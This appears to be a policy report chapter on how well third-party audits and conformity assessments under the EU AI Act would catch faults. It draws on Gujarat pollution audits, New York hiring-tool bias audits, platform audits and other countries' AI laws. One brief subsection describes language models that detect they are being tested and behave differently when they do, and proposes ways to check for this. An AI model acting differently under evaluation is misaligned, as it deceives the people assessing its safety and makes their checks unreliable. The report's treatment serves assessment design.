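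Assigning assessors and paying them a fixed daily rate from a pooled fund seems the best of these options for biometrics, because the number of systems is limited and the Commission will gain some experience of choosing assessors through the AI Office. This would require a change to Article 43, which lets the provider choose any notified body. In the meantime, a notifying authority could have independent experts repeat the tests behind a random sample of certificates. If they checked one certificate in 20 and recognised a bad one 60% of the time, a bad certificate would have a 3% chance of being discovered. In the example, that is enough to make leniency unprofitable if the penalty is loss of designation.

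## Do third-party audits find the faults they are meant to find?

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how many faults its third-party assessments will find. The evidence comes from pollution audits in India, bias audits of hiring software in New York and yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU. The study of the Indian audits is the most useful because independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements, showing how often the reports were false.

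### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat, a state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports. But factories paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

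Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory got.
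- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories.

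The old system produced very unreliable reports. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms choosing the better-paid work.

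The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in emissions. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit were unlikely to face severe penalties, even when auditors reported them honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

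The researchers made the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no group received the other changes without it. The old system already forced factories to change auditors every three years, and the auditors still filed false reports, so rotation alone was not enough.

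The new rules also did nothing about the roughly 30% of factories in each group that avoided the audit and filed no report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were among them. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually start to collude. The researchers estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to make the draw so that no official can influence it.

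### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. It applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool.

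The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though the employer may have broken other laws.

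If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure suits some tools badly, such as the CV screener from earlier sections, which passes only the top 20 applicants to the recruiter. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while men took 18 of the 20 places, and the auditor would report a perfect ratio of 1. The audit would also miss the screener's treatment of applicants over 50, because the law does not cover age. The screener selected 24% of them and 45% of younger applicants, a ratio of 0.53.

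For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one they use. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law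 did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of hiring for New York jobs. Nobody outside a company can tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

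Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the study began. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination claim.

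Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study found nine such ratios in 386, but counting audits instead of individual ratios may explain much of the difference. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread at random, about half of all reports will contain at least one.

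A low ratio can also arise by chance. If a fair tool selects 45% of both men and women, and the audit covers 100 of each, the lower selection rate will be less than four fifths of the higher one about one time in seven.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it selected all 50, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, but 28% could still be below 0.8 when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

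Some audits hardly examined the tool. The rules allow an auditor to use invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores don't differ systematically between groups, so the audit could not have found bias in the tool. The rules also let several employers pool their data, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. And 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law's definition requires.

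Many of these audits complied with the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also often had poor access, because most employers rent their tools and cannot give auditors access to the vendor's software or training data.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, and at first did so mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling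 of complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws in his AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to list their automated employment decision tools and to expect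 tougher enforcement from a department with more money and staff. It is not clear whether these changes have led to any fines under Local Law 144.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as removing illegal content, explaining how recommendations work and protecting minors. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that each company hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the report must include recommendations.

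The first audits appeared at the end of 2024 and covered 19 platforms and search engines. The accounting firm KPMG counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19, meaning that the auditor found the service non-compliant in general or in particular respects. If the companies had bought favourable reports, nearly all the opinions should have been clean. The next round covered 21 platforms and two search engines, and KPMG reported that duties on content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other duties.

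This is evidence that auditors chosen and paid by their clients sometimes report faults, but it is weaker evidence that they find most of them. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. If a platform had a 98% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all would be only about 3%, so even a lenient auditor would usually find something. No one has published repeat measurements like those the engineering colleges took in Gujarat, which would show what the auditors missed.

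A negative opinion also harms the client less than a refused certificate would. The platform has to respond to the recommendations but stays online, so its auditor may find it easier to be frank.

The platform audits have the same problem with undefined duties as the AI Act. Some of the first reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. An auditor can apply such a benchmark honestly and still pass a platform that set it too low. Disclosure at least lets outsiders see and object to the benchmark.

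Research on how well the audits work is only beginning. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors checked compliance with the rules on profiling minors, recommender systems and advertising based on sensitive data, and noted how little anyone knew about how effective such audits were. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed reports on 19 platforms and search engines. The audits are one way to verify the figures that platforms publish about themselves, which researchers have long doubted.

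### Trials of AI conformity assessment

A few teams have tested procedures modelled on the AI Act, but their trials did not measure the share of faults found. The best known procedure is capAI, from the University of Oxford, which turns ethical principles into criteria an assessor can verify. According to an undated description on artificialintelligenceact.eu, firms were helping to validate it. For a student thesis from 2022–23, van Schaik built software that guides users through capAI and documents each step, then interviewed industry professionals about the software's usability and effectiveness. Professionals' opinions of a tool cannot show whether it would have caught, for example, a biased CV screener.

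The trial of Fraunhofer's catalogue and the focus groups described earlier also did not measure how often assessors are wrong. Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of the Act's requirements with real companies, is best known for contributing to practical guides for providers. The guides help providers prepare but do not measure assessors' error rates either.

A better trial would use planted faults. An authority could prepare several versions of a face-matching system, each with a known defect, such as test photographs that also appear in the training data, a wrong threshold in the instructions or a hidden trigger. It would include some sound versions to catch assessors who object to everything. Several notified bodies would assess the versions without knowing which were faulty. If one body found 14 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and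 88%, a wide range but much more than is known now. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires an auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it.

### Which conditions carry over to AI?

The reformed audits in Gujarat and the bias audits in New York differed in several ways, and an assessment under Annex VII of the AI Act shares features with both.

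| Condition | Gujarat after the reform | New York | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | A lottery | The employer | The provider |
| Who pays | A central pool | The employer | The provider |
| What counts as a pass | A numerical limit for each pollutant | The law sets no minimum ratio | "Appropriate" levels, which standards may make more precise |
| Who repeats the measurements | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody as a matter of routine | Nobody as a matter of routine |
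| Who must give access | The factory that pollutes | The employer, who usually rents the tool | The provider, who built the system |

The AI Act clearly gives auditors better access than the New York law does. It places the duty on the provider, so the notified body can get the training data and question the engineers, which an auditor hired by an employer often cannot do.

The lesson about choosing and paying auditors probably applies here too, because notified bodies also depend on their clients for repeat business. But they are fewer and better known than Gujarat's small audit firms, and may have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives better incentives, but say recent American experience suggests that concentration is not enough without supervision. They also think assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn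 a client's business. A notified body that has spent months on the stadium system should presumably keep auditing it for the life of the certificate.

Repeat measurements could work even better for software than for chimneys. Emissions change from day to day, so one high reading after one low reading proves little, but a version of the stadium software can be kept unchanged. If the notified body stored that version and its test data, a second laboratory rerunning the test should get almost exactly the same error rates, and a large difference would be hard to excuse. The second laboratory would also have to use some new photographs, because rerunning a badly chosen test would not reveal that it was badly chosen.

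The hardest condition to reproduce is the numerical limit. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted to please the factory had to record a false number, which a second measurement could expose. An AI assessor can please a provider by accepting an easy test, a favourable metric or a low pass mark, while reporting only true numbers. The random test scores in New York are an extreme example. Assigning assessors at random would make them less inclined to be lenient, but repeating the test would not reveal this kind of leniency. The experiment's 80% reduction in false reports is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate for AI, except for claims that a standard has made precise, such as a false match rate at a stated threshold.

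The effect of an audit also depends on what the authorities do with it. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator was known to cut off their electricity. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, refusing the certificate is a similarly strong sanction. Under internal control, the market surveillance authority, much like the department in New York, has to find faults in documents that companies wrote about themselves. The Comptroller's review suggests that an authority with too little staff or expertise can miss most of them.

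Finally, companies can avoid an audit by deciding that the rules do not cover them. Gujarat's reform did not solve this problem, which in New York made the law's effect almost impossible to measure. Under the AI Act, a researcher could at least count the exempt recruitment tools in the EU database and ask an authority to check a sample, which nobody could do in New York. But the database will not include providers that have wrongly concluded that their product is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

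## How long does a certificate hold when the system changes?

An audit describes the version of a system that the auditor examined, but providers update AI systems frequently. The AI Act requires a new assessment after some changes and lets the provider plan others in advance so that they do not need one.

### Expiry, renewal and substantial modification

Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most four years for the stadium system and five for AI in a product. It can be renewed any number of times, but the notified body must reassess the system each time. Internal control involves no certificate, so the provider of the CV screener could rely on its 2027 assessment indefinitely, unless it makes a substantial modification to the system.

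A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its existing customers will go on using it. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a change leaves untouched. A new assessment may therefore cost much less than the first.

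When the stadium company reports a change, the notified body can require a new assessment or approve the change in a supplement, which expires with the existing certificate. Article 43(3) applies only parts of Annex VII to AI in products, and the rule on changes is not one of them, so the notified body's power over changes to tumour-detection software depends largely on medical device law.

### Changes planned in advance

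Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release from a new conformity assessment, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" also excludes any other change planned in the initial assessment, so a planned yearly retraining by the provider's engineers should also be exempt. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and test reports that cover them.

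The exemption gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes broadly. A notified body can object if the stadium company writes only that it "may improve the network from time to time". But nobody outside the CV screener's provider has to read its plan before release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more developed procedure for planned changes. Congress gave it a basis in law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

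- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan, whether software applies them automatically or engineers do. The FDA's nonbinding 2025 version of the guidance recommends the same three elements.

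*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a lung diagnostic, retrained it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it finds) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. For subgroups of patients, the new version could perform worse than the previous one only within a margin.

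The fixed targets are the better safeguard. If each update could lower a subgroup's sensitivity by two percentage points from the previous version, four updates could lower it by eight without any of them failing the comparison. US law avoids this problem in a related situation. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

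Few manufacturers used the option at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a change plan, including 15 in radiology. The count does not show whether the other manufacturers found a plan too much work or did not expect to change their devices much.

The EU could adopt the three parts through guidance or a standard, without changing the Act. The outside review would be harder to copy, because the FDA reviews every plan a device manufacturer submits, while most providers of Annex III systems will approve their own plans.

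### Four common changes

Schnurr describes versions of four common changes to a hiring tool and leaves open whether each is substantial. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. The table is therefore an interpretation of the definition, not settled law.

| Change | Existing assessment probably still holds | New assessment probably needed |
|---|---|---|
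| Retraining on new data | The provider planned it, the data are of the same kind, and the new version passes the original tests | The provider adds a new kind of data, or one group's error rate rises above the assessed limit |
| Moved decision threshold | The new value is within the range that the provider tested | The new value is outside that range |
| New group of users | The instructions and tests already cover them | The system moves to another use on the Annex III list, or to people missing from the tests |
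| Replaced underlying model | The provider planned the replacement and fixed the tests it must pass | The plan says only that the model may change, or does not mention it |

Retraining can make a system better on average but worse for some people. Suppose the stadium company retrains its network and the overall miss rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, while the false match rate for women over 60 doubles. The change affects compliance even though the overall miss rate improved, and the company will notice only if it tests each group again.

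**Moving the threshold** can change how often a system makes errors, even though the code and training data stay the same. If the club with 500 names on its list lowers the threshold until the false match rate rises from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200,000, it will get 100 false alerts per match instead of 10. A club that sets the threshold outside the range the company had assessed might itself become the provider, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. It would then have to find a notified body.

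**New users** can be new operators or new people whom the system assesses. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Schnurr considers a move from one listed use to another substantial, such as from screening applicants to evaluating staff for promotion. He finds the case less clear when a retailer that bought a screener for entry-level jobs starts using it for every vacancy. If the provider tested the screener only on applications from shop assistants, the measured error rates are weak evidence of how it performs on accountants, which is a good reason to require a new assessment.

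**A replaced model** is the clearest of the four cases. Even if the provider changed nothing else, every test result in the file describes the old model. A higher score on general benchmarks does not show that the new model ranks older applicants fairly.

Small changes can also add up. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. A less burdensome rule would be to compare every new version with the one originally assessed, instead of with its predecessor.

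The definition is least helpful where systems rely on each other's outputs. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients on the ward. The second system sets tighter alarm limits for patients the first rates as high-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the ward alarms may become less reliable. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should retest the combination.

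### Systems built on a general-purpose model

Suppose the CV screener is built on a large language model that another company runs on its own servers. The screener sends each CV and the job description to the model and gets back a score with reasons. The model's maker can retrain it, adjust its safety filters or withdraw it, and the screener's provider may find out only when the scores shift.

The definition of a substantial modification does not specify who makes the change. The provider could therefore need a new assessment because of an update it did not choose or notice.

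The provider of a high-risk system may have no contract with the company that updated the underlying model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes providers that rent a model through a cloud company and deal only with that company. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's models, so a firm that builds on such a product may depend on a supplier that lacks full information about the model. An AI agent may also call a search engine or another web service while it runs, and the operator of that service may not know that it is contributing to a high-risk system.

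To protect itself, the provider can insist on a fixed version of the model and on notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also rescore the same 500 CVs every night and investigate if the ranking changes more than it normally does between runs. Or it can download a model whose parameters are public and run it on its own computers, where nobody else can alter it, but then it has to do its own security work and may have to accept a less capable model.

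### What suppliers must share under Article 25

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July, strengthened the duties of suppliers. It extends them to providers of general-purpose models and makes breaches punishable. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted both changes (*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*).

Article 25(2) applies when somebody becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it or by turning another system into a high-risk one. The original provider loses that role for that system but must help the new provider. Where relevant, it has to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid these duties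 by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) covers companies whose products become part of a high-risk system, and now expressly names AI models. The supplier and the provider must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. In principle, even the maker of a freely downloadable general-purpose model needs an agreement with each high-risk provider that uses it, although it may not know who most of them are.

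Breaching either paragraph now carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as breaching a provider's main duties. But neither paragraph expressly requires a supplier to announce updates or keep an old version running. The screener's provider has to negotiate for those terms, and a small recruitment software firm has little leverage over a large model developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help if they included a notice period.

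Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use under Article 25(2) still owes assistance under Article 25(4), which has no such opt-out. He worries that suppliers will refuse to serve high-risk providers if their duties seem uncertain or excessive. Both of his papers belong to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from light duties, but their interest does not rule out the risk that a hospital would have a right to information and no supplier willing to sell to it.

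### When the system stays the same and the world changes

Performance drift is a gradual change in how well a system works as the data it processes stop resembling the data it was built on. A stadium's face recognition system can become less accurate as banned supporters age and no longer match their photographs, or when the club replaces its floodlights. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, a screener trained on older CVs may rate them all as equally polished.

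Drift alone does not trigger a new assessment, because a substantial modification has to be a change to the system itself. A certificate can therefore remain valid after the error rates in its annexes have gone out of date. The main protection is post-market monitoring, where the provider collects and reviews experience from use to see whether the system needs correcting. Surveillance audits can check that the provider is doing this.

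Monitoring catches false alerts much more easily than misses. If the stewards normally get 10 false alerts per match, 20 at one match is unlikely to be chance, and the club can see from the two photographs that the alerts were wrong. But nobody records the banned supporter who walks in unnoticed. To measure misses, the company could send 20 volunteers on a mock list through the turnstiles every month. Even if the miss rate had tripled from 2% to 6%, there would be a 29% chance that the system recognised all 20, so the company would need to combine many months of results.

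Similarly, an employer can discover that someone it hired is unsuitable, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. A hospital at least eventually learns about many missed tumours, though perhaps a year or two later and from another hospital. The provider of a recruitment screener can still watch for changes in the applications and in selection rates by age or sex, where it may lawfully collect those data. Such changes are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish that the screener has become less accurate.

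The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a notified body can ask how the provider would detect each kind of error. The Digital Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring plans for detecting data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

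### The grace period for older systems

The grace period for systems already on the market is generous to software providers. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a CV screener by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the screener to new customers without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The exemption has no end date unless the system is intended for public authorities.

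The Act does not define a "significant change" in design, and the phrase differs from "substantial modification". The recitals add to the uncertainty because, under them, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" but ends only after a significant change. Correcting a typing error should not matter on either reading. Moving a threshold within the existing settings probably leaves the design unchanged, while replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change. Providers and authorities could easily disagree about retraining.

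A screener built on somebody else's model may lose its exemption at a time the provider does not choose. If the model's maker withdraws the old version in 2029, the provider must switch to another and put the new design through the full procedure. A provider that runs its own model can keep the exemption by leaving the model unchanged. The Act's monitoring duties also do not apply during the grace period, so such a system could drift for years without the provider having to check it under the Act.

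### When a model recognises the test

Some recent language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model also behaves differently when it detects a test, good results may not carry over to normal use. An assessor should take this seriously for an agent that can send emails or change files, because the concern is what the agent might do when it appears to be unobserved.

Many high-risk systems are much simpler. The stadium network turns a face into numbers, and the tumour-detection software turns an X-ray into a score. Neither reasons about why it has received an image, so that reason for distrusting tests doesn't apply to them. A provider can still tune such a system to a known test, but this is an older problem, and the usual remedy is fresh test data.

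The CV screener built on a language model falls between these cases. Its task is narrow, and an assessor can make the test look like ordinary work by mixing invented applications with real ones. The assessor could also submit the same 200 CVs twice, once in the normal format and once under a heading such as "evaluation set". If the two sets of scores differed by more than scores from two ordinary runs do, the test results would be weak evidence of how the screener treats real applicants.

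## Which laws outside the EU require similar assessments?

South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Brazil and the US state of Colorado have each adopted or drafted an AI law that singles out risky systems. Only Vietnam's clearly requires an outside certificate before such a system goes into use, and only for six kinds of system. The others mostly leave the assessment to the company that makes or uses the AI. New York City's audit law is stricter about independence but covers only tools for hiring and promotion.

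### Where the five laws stand

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The law also applies to companies outside Korea (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). A government agency published guidelines on the same day, including one on "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of high-risk AI (DLA Piper).

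Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. The state news agency's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025) reports that the law's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on EU and Korean models. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, an implementing decree followed on 1 May, and the official list of high-risk systems has applied since 15 August.

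Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026 (EY (2025)).

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has delayed its vote. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur was still writing his report and that a vote depended on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026)). A month later Congress postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)). In August an advisory council of Congress was still debating whether AI companies should pay journalists and other content producers for their material (Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026)).

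Colorado adopted its AI Act in 2024. The governor signed it with reservations and asked for changes, and in 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Pressure for a rewrite continued, so the law's requirements may now differ from the 2024 text.

### The five laws side by side

The Brazilian column describes the version that the Senate passed, and the Colorado column the act as adopted in 2024.

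| Question | South Korea | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Brazil (bill) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is high risk? | AI with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights in listed areas | 46 systems on a government list | Systems whose disruption or shutdown could cause an emergency or serious damage | Listed uses | AI that is a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
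| Must an outside body assess it? | No, but developers must make an effort to get certified | Yes for 6 systems; optional for 40 | Only to join a list of "trusted" systems, and possibly for critical infrastructure | No; the companies responsible assess its impact | No; the deployer assesses its impact or hires someone to do it |
| Which criteria apply? | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, transparency | General rules for auditing information systems, plus training data and banned functions | Effects on fundamental rights and measures to reduce harm | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
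| Certificate or register? | Voluntary certificate | Certificate for the 6; results on a public portal | Published lists of trusted systems | Public database | Neither; companies publish statements |
| Do foreign certificates count? | No express rule | The state "encourages" recognition | No express rule | Not automatically | An assessment made for another law counts if it is similar enough |
| What are the sanctions? | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Administrative or criminal penalties, with details left to the government | Left to other laws | Up to R$50 million per breach, capped for companies at 2% of the group's Brazilian turnover | Up to $20,000 per violation |

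Nearly all the laws in the table mention risk management, documentation and human oversight, which makes them look more alike than they are. They differ much more in which systems they cover and in what an assessor has to find out.

### High risk in Vietnam often means no human approval

Vietnam's law defines high-risk AI broadly, as systems that could significantly harm people, organisations or the state. But in practice only systems on a sectoral list carry the heavier duties, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains.

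Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* counts 31 of the 46 entries in transport, seven in ethnic affairs and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in the courts. No entry covers employment, so the CV screener from earlier sections is not high-risk in Vietnam, although it would be in the EU. The tumour-detection software is not high-risk in Vietnam either, because the healthcare entries cover only surgical systems and robots.

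The official list, LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also attaches conditions to each entry. About two thirds of the entries apply only if the system acts without some form of human approval or supervision. A credit-scoring system, for example, is listed only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank.

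A bank can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by having an officer approve each decision. An officer who handles 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. It is debatable whether that counts as independent approval, and the bank decides first because providers classify their own systems. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if a banker makes the final decision, because it profiles individuals.

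The evidence on human oversight seems to support the EU's approach better. In a European Commission experiment, for example, bankers and recruiters followed unfair AI recommendations as readily as fair ones.

The entries in Vietnam's list are much more specific than the EU's, so the maker of an automatic runway-closure system can easily find the one that applies. A short list also makes sense for a country that is only starting to organise its assessors.

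South Korea's definition is closer to the EU's. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists areas such as hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of school pupils, and lets a presidential decree add others. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the ministry, and the draft decree of November 2025 provided for a 30-day procedure (Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*). The EU Act offers providers no comparable way to get an official answer before release.

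### Kazakhstan asks what happens if the system stops

Kazakhstan's AI law, published in translation as Adilet's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines risk differently. Article 17 bases a system's risk level on the consequences of its "disruption or termination". A system is high-risk if its failure could cause, among other harms, a social or technological emergency or significant damage to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. The owner decides which level applies.

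This is a natural way to classify software that balances a power grid, where the main danger is that it stops working, but a poor way to classify software that does harm while working as designed. The CV screener's owner could reasonably rate it as minimal or medium risk, because a week-long breakdown would only mean that recruiters had to read the applications themselves. Yet when the screener runs without a fault, it selects older applicants far less often than younger ones.

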